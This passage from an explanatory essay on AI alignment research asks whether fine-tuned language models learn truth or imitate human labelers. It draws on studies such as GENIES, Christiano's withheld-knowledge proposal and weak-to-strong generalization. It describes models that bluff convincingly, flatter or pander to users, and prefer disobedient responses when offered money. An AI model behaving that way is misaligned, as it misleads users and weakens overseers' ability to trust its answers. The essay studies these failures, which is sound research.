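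| Questions and scoring | Truthful predictor | Human-imitating predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, against the truth | 800 (80.0%) | 784 (78.4%) |
| All 1,000, against the people's answers | 784 (78.4%) | 800 (80.0%) |
| The 20 disagreement questions, against the truth | 16 (80%) | 0 (0%) |

The gap in the first row is 1.6 points. The standard error of a score of 80 percent on 1,000 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so chance could easily produce or hide a gap that size.

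A larger test of the same kind would not solve the problem, because researchers don't know a model's competence in advance. With 100,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.13 points, but a score of 78.4 percent could still come from either a human-imitating predictor with a competence of 80 percent or a truthful one with slightly lower competence.

The second row is closer to a developer's situation, because the developer has people's answers and no independent access to the truth. If the answer key contains a false belief that people share, it favors the human-imitating predictor, just as the same kind of error in the training labels does.

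If the 20 disagreement questions are yes-or-no questions, a failed imitation gives the true answer. The truthful predictor then has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, and the human-imitating predictor has a 20 percent chance. Each right answer is therefore four times as probable from the truthful predictor, and each wrong answer is four times as probable from the human-imitating one. If the answers are independent, a result of 16 right and 4 wrong is 4¹², or about 17 million, times as probable from the truthful predictor. On the full test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a score of exactly 800 would be only about 1.6 times as probable from the truthful predictor, even if we already knew that the predictor's competence was 80 percent.

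So researchers can learn more from twenty well-chosen questions than from a hundred thousand ordinary ones. But to choose them, someone has to know both the right answer and the mistake that the imitated people would make. Experts can do this for popular misconceptions, and Clymer and colleagues included several such tests, among them puzzles to which many people give a quick wrong answer. But no one can do it for the questions that matter most to a developer, because no one can answer them.

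### Which human the model would imitate

As with the lightning question, a human-imitating predictor's answer depends on whom it imitates. It could imitate the labeler of the easy questions, an expert, the author of the answer key or the general public.

| Imitated person or group | Answers to college science questions | Where imitation departs from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A person with 3rd-grade knowledge | Mostly guesses | Nearly everything beyond 3rd grade |
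| The general public | Guesses and common misconceptions | Popular errors and most technical subjects |
| An expert in the subject | Mostly right | Errors common in the field, and questions beyond it |
| The author of the answer key | Whatever the key has | Errors in the key |

Llama-2-70b can answer college questions after seeing a few third-grade examples. This is evidence that it isn't imitating a person with third-grade knowledge, but it could still be imitating an expert. A chemistry professor and a bright eight-year-old would label most third-grade questions identically, so the model could fit the examples by imitating either one, and it saw plenty of text by professors in pretraining.

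Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples work because truth is the same property at every level of difficulty. Imitation could explain the result just as simply. A prompt containing ten exam questions with correct answers looks like part of an answer key, and whoever writes an answer key knows the material at the level of the test, whether that is third-grade or college science. A model that has learned to imitate the key's author would therefore also move from easy questions to hard ones without learning anything new.

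A score higher than a human expert's would not rule out imitation either. A model that copies one typical expert, errors included, can do no better than that expert. It can do better if it instead gives the answer experts are most likely to give, because this leaves out errors that only one of them would make. For example, if three experts are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. Only the errors that experts share limit such a model, and nobody has a good count of those.

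Some errors in answer keys are slips in calculation, and others reflect common mistakes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the abilities of AI systems, runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of these and removed 7. If a wrong entry comes from a slip in a long calculation, neither predictor is likely to match it, so both probably lose the point. If it reflects a common mistake, the human-imitating predictor is more likely to match it than the truthful one.

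The choice of human is also a weak point in the case for imitation. If its supporters can choose the imitated person after seeing the results, their hypothesis fits any score and so predicts none. They have to name the person or group first, so that others can look for questions that person or group would get wrong. The better informed the imitated person is, the fewer such questions there are and the less harm the imitation does. A model that answered every medical question as the best specialists would could be very useful, whatever it was computing. Problems would arise on questions the specialists get wrong, or with plans whose effects they cannot follow, as in the diamond example.

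### Christiano's experiment with withheld knowledge

One way to get disagreement questions is to deliberately keep some human knowledge out of training. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes how to do this with a model such as GPT-3, which has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Suppose its trainers speak only English. With a grammar book and a dictionary, they can grade its answers about French grammar and the meaning of French words, but not about tone, such as whether a writer is angry or sad. They train the model on questions about grammar and word meaning, then test it on questions about tone. Bilingual speakers, who did not grade tone during training, grade the test answers.

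Christiano lays this out as a grid. The columns are kinds of knowledge (grammar, definitions and tone), and the rows are uses of that knowledge (predicting text and answering questions accurately). The model already uses all three kinds to predict text, because the next word depends on tone as well as grammar. Training teaches it to answer questions about grammar and definitions accurately, and the experiment tests whether it also answers questions about tone accurately without being trained on them. A poor result would mean that the model had failed to report what it knew, since researchers would already have evidence that it knew something about tone.

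Tone may simply be harder than grammar, so Christiano advises against comparing scores across columns. It is better to fix one kind of question for the test and compare a model that trained on it with one that did not. The SGR rests on the same comparison. He also suggests other ways to divide the data:

- training on German and Spanish and testing on French
- training on sentences at first- to eighth-grade reading level and testing at college level
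- training on fiction and news and testing on informal dialogue

The later experiments with school grades are close to the second of these, though with science questions instead of translation.

The people who supplied the labels had only a dictionary, and a model that imitates them will do badly on tone, so success would rule out imitation of those people. But a model that imitates a bilingual speaker would pass. The college questions have the same limit, because in both experiments people have to know the withheld answers to grade them.

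Christiano's biggest concern about the design is that honest answers to questions about French sentences resemble text the model saw in pretraining, while convincing but false answers do not. This resemblance could make honesty easier to learn in the experiment, but it would not help on tasks that no human knows how to do. He thought the best remedy was to use a field without any such text, for example by training a system to play StarCraft and then having it explain the game to a person. For Go, trainers could ask whether a group of stones is alive or dead. One commenter suggested an artificial task, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points, where a model could learn to report some of its intermediate results. The model would have no human commentary on those networks to imitate.

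He guessed that training on two kinds of question and testing on a third would fail, but he thought success much more likely if trainers also rewarded answers about tone for being plausible. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent. He expected any failures in models like GPT-3 to have mundane causes, because he did not think such models would yet learn to tell people what they want to hear. If these models generalized well, that tendency would become the main remaining reason for pessimism. If they instead learned to bluff convincingly about tone while answering honestly about grammar, he thought this would seriously challenge the most optimistic views.

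One of the more pessimistic commenters put the chance of a negative result above 80 percent and warned that rewarding plausibility would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, so the remaining errors would be harder to find. Christiano replied that stricter checks rule out more and more of the bad ways to answer, until the question is whether telling the truth is the easiest way to pass them all. That is a reasonable hope for models that bluff carelessly, but a weaker one for a model that predicts what the checkers will accept, since it can pass new checks to the extent that it can predict them.

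Another commenter doubted that the result would be easy to interpret. A model's knowledge of tone is a matter of degree, and training on correct answers about tone adds to it. Suppose a model trained on tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10 percent of the time, and one trained only for coherence does so 17 percent of the time. The extra errors could come from bluffing, missing knowledge or uncertainty about what the word "tone" covers. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result, but would learn more from reading the individual answers on which the two models differed. The commenter also thought that making a model ten times larger might matter more than any improvement in its training, which would make the effect hard to see. Christiano expected improved training to matter more than size when the task was to explain sentences, but he agreed that differences in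 size could make the effects hard to measure.

Both sides agreed that a negative result would count against the hope that honesty carries over by itself to questions people cannot check, but not against the separate hope that AI systems can help people check more questions. For example, AI systems could summarize the arguments on each side or divide a hard question into smaller ones.

In later experiments, Wang and colleagues tested ways to increase honesty in several models that state things they believe to be false. The two best approaches were fine-tuning the models on generic examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. Broad training against deception can therefore help with specific lies. But the researchers could recognize the lies only because they knew the truth in each setting, so these experiments cannot show how a model would answer questions too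 hard for any human.

### What new mathematics can show

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that no person had proved. This seems to directly refute premise 2, because a model can't be predicting people's answer to a problem if people have no answer.

Not every impressive mathematics score is evidence of this kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the original set as 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians, some of which can take experts weeks. Models' final answers are scored automatically against an answer key, so the problems have known solutions, even though they are not public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved a Tier 4 problem "that no model had solved before", but a person had already solved it. Newer models have scored well above that record. Still, even a perfect score on Tier 4 would not show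 that a model had gone beyond what the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew.

The same account reports that OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.4 and funded FrontierMath, had access to the solutions of 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of these and 55 percent of the problems that Epoch AI had kept to itself. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that access to the solutions helped, so memorization is a less likely explanation for the score. The result is not evidence against imitation, because a model would have to do much of the same mathematics to predict what a mathematician would find after weeks of work. On such problems, truthful and human-imitating predictors may differ very little, even in what they compute.

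*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test that has no answer key because its 68 problems are conjectures posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 unsolved problems in his catalog. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, scored 3 percent, or two problems.

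Those two solutions cannot be copies of what any mathematician had said, so they refute the claim that a language model can only repeat answers people already have. But a human-imitating predictor can also give answers that people would accept, and mathematicians accept a proof that Lean has checked. Such a predictor therefore has to produce a valid proof, just as a truthful one does. A disagreement question needs an answer that is false but acceptable to people, or true but unacceptable to them, and both are rare when the checker is reliable.

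The checker also changes what a system can learn from. A developer who wants a model to prove harder theorems can reward it whenever Lean accepts a proof, without knowing the proof in advance. Because the model can then train on problems that no person has solved, a good result no longer shows that training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. To show that, researchers would need to know that the model had trained only on easy problems. Even then, if a checker were available during the test, the system could use it to discard failed attempts and would not have to judge its own work honestly.

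Questions about a business strategy or a complicated plan have no such checker. The mathematical results still matter here because they make it more credible that a model can hold knowledge that no person has. The original worry about the two predictors depends on models holding such knowledge, which was mostly hypothetical in 2021.

People's ability to review the output is also under strain. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, held that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly. On that view, existing models' good behavior came from the range where people could detect and correct mistakes, and was weak evidence about behavior beyond it. By August 2026, *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* was relaying Alexander Gerko's complaint that there were too few mathematicians to process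 the existing AI-produced results. The correctness of a Lean proof does not depend on human readers, but when nobody has time to study an informal argument, people may accept it because it looks right.

A more direct test would use the model's unchecked statements. Before a system starts work on an open conjecture, researchers could ask it whether the conjecture is true and record what most specialists believe. If a proof or disproof in Lean later showed the specialists to be wrong, the earlier answer would show whether the model had shared their mistake. The test would need many such cases, and a model that shared the mistake might not have known better at the time. Researchers could also ask about the problems that a system fails to solve. Astra left 66 of the 68 conjectures open. Its honesty could be tested more directly by seeing whether it admits this to someone without a checker or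 presents a convincing but faulty argument than by looking at the two proofs.

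## The case that training selects whatever feature is most familiar

Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. The good answers are true, but they are also helpful and fluent, and they read like the work of a polite, well-informed person on the internet. The model could get every training pair right by using any one of these features. Optimists expect it to settle on truth, and those who worry about imitation expect it to predict the labeler. A third view is that fine-tuning favors neither in particular and picks whichever feature fits the examples and is already most prominent in the model after pretraining.

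A feature's salience is how readily training picks it up. If a feature helped predict millions of documents in pretraining, the model probably represents it strongly, and a small change in the parameters is enough to make the output depend on it. Truth may be such a feature, but so may sounding like a confident expert. If the familiar-feature hypothesis is right, training selects the truthful predictor wherever truth is the most salient feature that fits the training data.

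Most of the evidence comes from GENIES, the benchmark that Clymer and colleagues published in November 2023.

### Generalization analogies

Aerospace engineers test parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers because they can't risk a failure in flight. Clymer and colleagues propose to test training methods similarly. They use 69 pairs of data distributions, training a model on one distribution in each pair (the source) and testing whether the intended behavior generalizes to the other (the target). A method that succeeds on many varied pairs is more likely to generalize to questions that nobody can check. This argument fails if the pairs lack whatever makes generalizing to those questions hard, so the pairs need to differ in many ways.

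The models in the benchmark are reward models. The researchers took LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, and replaced its last layer with a new, randomly initialized one that gives each response a single score. For two responses to the same instruction, with scores *s₁* and *s₂*, the model's probability that the first is better is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s₁* − *s₂*))

The better response is the one that follows the instruction, on any commonsense reading. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Clymer and colleagues chose instruction-following over honesty because a developer could, in principle, instruct a model to behave in any other way.

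A training method may use only data from the source distribution. It must evaluate target examples one at a time. Each example contains one clearly good and one clearly bad response, so a method that had access to all of them at once could sort them into two groups more easily than it could sort real data. The rules also restrict adding to the source data or having the model write more of it. A method that generated examples of bribery, for example, would remove the difference that one of the source-target pairs is meant to test.

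The 69 pairs fall into eight categories. In the first six, the target is very different from the source, and Clymer and colleagues call these shifts extreme. The pairs in the last two expose a particular error.

| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The ability required | Python programming to US history |
| Quality | How good both responses are | Judging poor responses to judging better ones |
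| Difficulty | How many English speakers could judge the answer | Easy puzzles to hard ones |
| Pretraining similarity | Resemblance to internet text | Ordinary Python to Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Language or format | English to Spanish |
| Context | The setting in which a skill is used | Answering math questions to writing them |
| Unwanted personas | The more human-like response is now often the wrong one | Ordinary instructions to offers of money for disobeying |
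| Spurious cues | A feature that went with good responses now goes with bad ones | Good responses are shorter, then longer |

ChatGPT wrote many of the examples, so some labels may be wrong. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with about 94 percent of the labels. Agreement was only 61 percent on a dataset about which of two comments in an online debate forum had received more upvotes.

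### Hard puzzles and bribes

In a Raven's matrix, shapes in a grid follow a rule, and the solver works out what belongs in the empty cell. The source distribution contains easy puzzles, and the target distribution contains much harder ones. After fine-tuning on the easy puzzles, LLaMA-30B scored 75 percent on the hard ones, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The bribery pair is meant to test whether a model has learned to recognize responses that follow the instruction or responses that a helpful person with ordinary motives would write. The source distribution mixes everyday instructions and exam questions, and a response there that fits the first description also fits the second, so a model could learn either. In a simplified version of one target example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, and not to answer in capitals even though doing so would earn $100. The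 good response is in ordinary letters and the bad one is in capitals. The offer of money separates the two descriptions because a person with ordinary motives might well answer in capitals to get it.

This pair therefore tests instruction-following in the way that a disagreement question tests truthfulness. Hard Raven puzzles can't provide such a test, because a competent person solves them correctly, so a predictor that imitates that person gives the same answers as a truthful one.

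### The two scores

A low score on the target can mean that training selected the wrong feature or that the model lacks the skill. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues measure three accuracies on the target distribution. *S* is the accuracy after tuning on source data. *T* is the accuracy after tuning on target data, which estimates what the model is capable of. *Z* is the accuracy of the untuned model when it picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability.

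For this last measurement, the model's probabilities are averaged over the tokens of a response, on a logarithmic scale:

L(*r*) = (1/|*r*|) Σ log P(*t*)

Here |*r*| is the number of tokens in response *r*, and P(*t*) is the probability of token *t*. The perplexity of the response is e^−L, so probable text has low perplexity. For example, a response of two tokens that each have probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. The untuned model picks the first response.

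The two scores are

Elicitation = *S* / *T*

Differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*

Elicitation is meant to measure the share of questions within the model's ability that it answers correctly after source training. Differential elicitation includes only the part of this that comes from the training, because a model that already picks the right responses before tuning has little to gain.

For example, a reward model trained on Python problems has an accuracy of 58.8 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The untuned model reaches 40.7 percent, and a model tuned on TruthfulQA itself reaches 93.9 percent. Elicitation is therefore 58.8 / 93.9, or 63 percent, and differential elicitation is (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9, or 19 percent.

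| Source | Target | *S* | *Z* | *T* | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% | 19% |
| Python problems | Requests for wrong answers to science questions | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% | 25% |
| Math | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% | −3% |
| Raven's matrices | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 13% | −24% |
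| Raven's matrices | Pandering to the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% | 44% |

When *T* is close to 100 percent, guessing would earn an elicitation of about 50 percent, so that score does not mean the method elicited half of the model's ability. Differential elicitation cannot reach 100 percent unless *Z* is zero. In the TruthfulQA example, a perfect method would score (93.9 − 40.7) / 93.9, or 57 percent. Hase and colleagues' SGR divides by the available gain instead, which gives (58.8 − 40.7) / (93.9 − 40.7), or 34 percent, in this example.

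*T* can also overstate what the model could do before tuning, because tuning on the target can teach it something new. Clymer and colleagues found that a LLaMA model with only 7 billion parameters reached 99 percent on puzzles about ranking seven materials by density after tuning on them, and they suspect that it had built a small circuit for that one task. They also call the models' performance after tuning on Raven's matrices suspiciously good. In such cases, the elicitation score can be low because the model lacked the skill before tuning, not because the training method failed to bring it out. Clymer and colleagues limited tuning to 650 examples to reduce this problem.

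Target data can also contain giveaways. In the datasets about pandering to the user, certain prompts always go with certain correct answers, so a model tuned on that data could score well without learning to resist the user's opinion. To estimate *T* for these datasets, the researchers used versions with those prompts removed. Even a *T* free of both problems would not show that the model has any general representation of following instructions, since the model might get the target right by using features that work only on that target.

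### Good transfer on extreme shifts, failure on the others

LLaMA-30B transferred well across large differences in subject. After Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA to judge Python programs, it judged answers about US history with an elicitation of 87 percent. Elicitation was 96 percent from ordinary Python to the version with altered syntax, and averaged 85 percent across the extreme shifts.

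On the shifts that expose an error, average elicitation was 53 percent, about the same as guessing. Models that did well on extreme shifts failed on these too, as the table shows for those trained on Python and Raven's matrices. Without these failures, the other results would have supported the idea that a little fine-tuning brings out a general concept of a good response.

The individual failures differ in kind. Clymer and colleagues write that models trained on ordinary instructions prefer disobedient responses when someone offers $100 for them, but their published scores imply an average accuracy of about 50 percent on the bribery data, so the reward model chose the obedient response about as often as the disobedient one. On requests for wrong answers to science questions, the scores imply an accuracy of about 10 percent. The reward model nearly always chose the right answer, even though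 the instruction asked for a wrong one.

Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models were no more accurate on the exposing shifts, on average. Accuracy on the extreme shifts did rise with size, and faster than it did for untuned models, so a developer who tracked only those shifts would have seen steady progress. Still, small models' results predicted those of large models well. Across all 69 pairs, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the 30-billion-parameter model's, and even the 3-billion-parameter model's correlated at 0.74. Clymer and colleagues warn that these results cover only a tenfold range of sizes.

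For most shifts, a few examples from the target completely changed the outcome. When the researchers replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with target ones, a model that had pandered to the user stopped doing so. This is easy to explain if the model already represents the relevant difference and training only has to select it. A learned preference for shorter responses was harder to change. It persisted even when 10 percent of the training examples favored longer ones, and the model may have memorized these exceptions.

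### The perplexity explanation

After training on the source examples, the model's accuracy correlated at 0.7 with the untuned model's accuracy. Training seemed to generalize well where good responses were also the more probable text, and badly where they were improbable. The fine-tuned and untuned models also tended to make the same mistakes. They agreed on 70 percent of target examples, while the fine-tuned model was right on only 66 percent. Clymer and colleagues point out that it would have scored higher at predicting which response is more probable under the untuned model.

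Agreement of 70 percent is higher than it would be if the two judges' errors were independent. With independent errors, a judge who was right 66 percent of the time and one who was right 60 percent of the time would agree on about 53 percent of examples.

This result is harder to explain for a reward model than for a text generator. A text generator starts out favoring probable text, but the reward model's new last layer is random, so there is no reason to expect it to score probable responses higher before training. If the researchers had swapped the labels for good and bad, the reward model would have learned the opposite preference just as easily.

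Clymer and colleagues considered three explanations for why the untuned model does badly on some targets. One of them, that those targets are too hard for it, explains very little, because *T* was close to 100 percent on most targets and its correlation with accuracy after source training was below 0.07.

Another possibility is that training teaches the model to use perplexity itself as a cue. Correct responses tend to be more predictable because there are fewer ways to be right than wrong. For example, when asked for Saturn's largest moon, a model trained on text about the planets assigns "Titan" a higher probability than "Europa", so a judge that used only probability would choose correctly. In the source data, the good response had the lower perplexity in 78 percent of cases for the extreme shifts and in 67 percent for the others.

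If the model learned this cue from the source data, it should rely on the cue more when the cue is more accurate on that data. The researchers checked whether the perplexity rule's accuracy on a source predicted how many mistakes the tuned and untuned models shared on the target. The correlation was only 0.2. They had also expected larger models to rely less on a rough cue, but the overlap in mistakes grew with model size.

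Clymer and colleagues also trained models on sources where the good response usually had the higher perplexity. The correlation between the tuned and untuned models' accuracy disappeared. If models simply learned perplexity as a cue, the correlation should have become negative, because a model that prefers improbable responses would do worst where the untuned model did best. The researchers don't think this refutes the idea, since many of these sources were narrow and the good responses often contained the same words, which would have been an easier cue to learn.

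Their remaining explanation is that features common in the pretraining data are more salient. For example, the model might learn to recognize helpful or agreeable characters. Such characters are common in internet text, so its choices would resemble those of a perplexity rule without depending on perplexity. They say their results are only weak evidence for this.

The test with reversed sources is also a problem for this explanation. If an agreeable manner is the most salient feature and the good responses in the source lack it, the easiest solution is to prefer responses without it. That should also have produced a negative correlation, unless the models learned something even more obvious instead, such as the repeated words. The perplexity results therefore show that fine-tuned reward models inherit something from pretraining, but they don't identify the feature.

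### The fifteen hardest pairs

The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 varied source-target pairs on which standard fine-tuning does badly. Clymer and colleagues tried seven methods on them. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It averages the activations for good and bad source responses separately and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then picks whichever of two new responses has activations further along that direction.

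Mass Mean Shift reached a differential elicitation of 12 percent. A method that matched *T* on every pair would reach about 48 percent, so Mass Mean Shift achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. LoRA fine-tuning and contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, each reached 4 percent. Few-shot prompting with five source examples reached 1 percent.

Mass Mean Shift's advantage over LoRA comes partly from how the researchers chose the pairs. They picked pairs where ordinary fine-tuning generalizes badly, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage against any method that fails on different pairs. Over all the extreme shifts, the two methods tied at 7 percent. A large part of the 12 percent also comes from one pair, where good responses are shorter in the source and longer in the target. Mass Mean Shift scored 63 percent there, and random guessing scored 52 percent,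 because the untuned model does much worse than chance on that target.

Mass Mean Shift scored at or below roughly chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. Judging by the per-pair scores, these include the bribery data, the common misconceptions and the requests for wrong answers. No method with published per-pair scores beat guessing by more than a point on the bribery data. Reading a direction from the activations thus has the same problem as fine-tuning. If following instructions and sounding like a helpful person always go together in the source data, the average difference between good and bad responses contains both.

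### Misconceptions and tempting answers

The pairs whose targets contain human errors are the most relevant to the choice between the two predictors, and they do not all favor the same one. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-30B preferred the popular falsehood to the truth on 59 percent of the TruthfulQA pairs, as one would expect of a model trained to continue internet text. The published scores imply that after LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it chose the truth about 64 percent of the time. A predictor that reliably imitated people who hold these misconceptions would have scored close to zero, and a truthful one with the knowledge that *T* suggests would have scored about 94 percent.

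The result lies between these and has several possible explanations. The model may imitate people who share some of the misconceptions, or it may combine several features, including truth. *T* may also be too high, for example if the true answers in the dataset share a cautious style that a model can learn to recognize.

The benchmark counts the model as failing on requests for wrong answers because it ignored the instruction. A model that always preferred true statements would fail in the same way. On this target, the familiar feature may well have been truth, or something very close to it, such as the answer a knowledgeable person would give. A benchmark of instruction-following cannot distinguish between the two.

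The results for the model trained on Raven's matrices are harder to reconcile with any single predictor. It resisted pandering to the user 94 percent of the time, but on one set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, it chose that answer 87 percent of the time. A truthful predictor with the necessary skill should have done well on both tests, and a predictor of ordinary human responses should have done badly on both. With LoRA, training on everyday instructions and exam questions gave only about 42 percent on the pandering test. The difference fits the familiar-feature reading, since everyday instructions come with agreeable responses and grids of shapes do not. However, Clymer and colleagues did not investigate what the model had learned from the grids, so this explanation is a guess made after the fact.

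A wrong choice on the tempting puzzles is also weak evidence that the model represents human psychology. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs $0.10, but it costs $0.05. A model can arrive at $0.10 by imitating people or by subtracting the two numbers in the question.

These results come from reward models that compare two finished responses, and Clymer and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to models that write their own responses. Training such a model would also demand more of the reward model than the benchmark does, because the model being trained might learn to exploit the rare cases where the reward model is wrong. As with the school tests, a model that imitates well-informed people could also get a perfect score.

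### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 69 pairs on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests reward models built on six newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, using paraphrased or translated responses and changes of subject. These shifts resemble the extreme shifts, on which even LLaMA-30B did well. Other recent work is relevant to parts of the familiar-feature interpretation.

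*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares how ten leading reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Those built on Google's Gemma models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to these words before any training on preferences.

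They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model on the same roughly 77,000 human preferences, with identical settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. About 100,000 preferences from another dataset largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen.

The result from Christian and colleagues makes the perplexity finding less puzzling, because it shows that a reward model can inherit preferences from pretraining despite its new last layer. GENIES used at most 650 training examples per source, far fewer than were needed to overcome the inherited preferences in their experiments. But the question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer, and preference data about chat responses contains little information about it, so inherited preferences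 can have more influence than they would on a question of fact. Christian and colleagues did not test whether pretraining also determines if a reward model prefers truth to popular error.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the misconception test in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They prompted the model with solved examples in which the true claims sound true and the false claims sound false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested it on claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and claims that sound true to many people but are false, such as that frogs are reptiles. Because the solved examples fit both "true" and "sounds true", the model's answers to the test claims show which of the two it used.

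The researchers ran this test on copies of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of openly documented models, saved at many points during pretraining. The models repeatedly switched between what sounds true and what is true, even after trillions of tokens, rather than moving steadily from the first to the second. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests where a shallow rule competes with the intended one. In one, the answers to the solved arithmetic problems in the prompt are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can either continue the series or work out the new problem. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81 percent of the new problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten common datasets remained stable over the same course of pretraining.

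These results support the idea that a model can hold both features at once and that ordinary scores do not show which one it will use. They also suggest that "familiar" may mean more than common in the pretraining data. If a feature's prominence depended only on how common it was, it should change slowly, since the data were randomly shuffled. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training affect which ones dominate. When they continued pretraining the model on text selected to favor one side in the arithmetic test, its behavior stabilized in the intended direction.

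A model that preferred truth on one dataset did not necessarily do so on another. The correlation between datasets was usually low, though higher in larger models. Larger models also chose the intended rule more often, which is more encouraging than GENIES, where results on the exposing shifts did not improve with model size. But most of these tests use prompts, and Wen and colleagues did not fine-tune models on true and false claims, so the results do not directly show what training on easy questions would select.

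### Whether one pair can predict another

The use of analogies assumes that generalization has some regularity that measurements can reveal. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found one such regularity. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice in one field or to flatter the user, then measured how often the models did the same in other fields. The two rates approximately followed the equation

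Φ⁻¹(*p*_target) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_source)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would give unsafe home repair advice about 31 percent of the time. If the first rate rose to 84 percent, the second would rise to about 54 percent.

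For a given pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted all five models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth well for flattery (median R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect prediction) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery, which was about as common in new fields as in the training field.

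Flattery therefore fits the familiar-feature reading, because a model that picks it up in one field applies it everywhere. The lines also somewhat support the method of analogies, since researchers can measure a pair of fields on a few models and forecast the result for another model. But each pair of fields has its own line, and Mukherjee and colleagues had to measure behavior in both fields to fit it. To fit the line from easy questions to questions nobody can check, researchers would need to know how often models answer the second kind truthfully.

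## What models learn when the supervisor is wrong

Researchers can test directly whether a model copies mistakes by training it on labels they know contain errors. Every question the labeler got wrong is then a disagreement question to which the researchers know the true answer.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained a large language model on fallible labels from a much smaller one. The small model stands in for people who supervise a system that knows more than they do.

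### A small teacher and a large student

Burns and colleagues first fine-tune the small model on correct labels, which makes it a passable but error-prone teacher, and have it label a fresh set of questions. They then fine-tune the large model on these labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores on test questions:

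PGR = (Student − Weak) / (Ceiling − Weak)

Here "Weak" is the teacher's score. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student gets 75 percent. The student gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50 percent. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The PGR resembles the SGR, but it starts from the teacher's score instead of the untrained model's. In the example, the large model might already answer 75 percent of the questions correctly with a simple prompt, which would give it a PGR of 50 percent without its having learned anything from its teacher. This could happen in practice, since Burns and colleagues found that on many tasks, prompting their largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

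The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They solved chess puzzles, predicted which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, and answered yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets. Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of model sizes, but how much they gained depended on the task.

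| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when student and teacher are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

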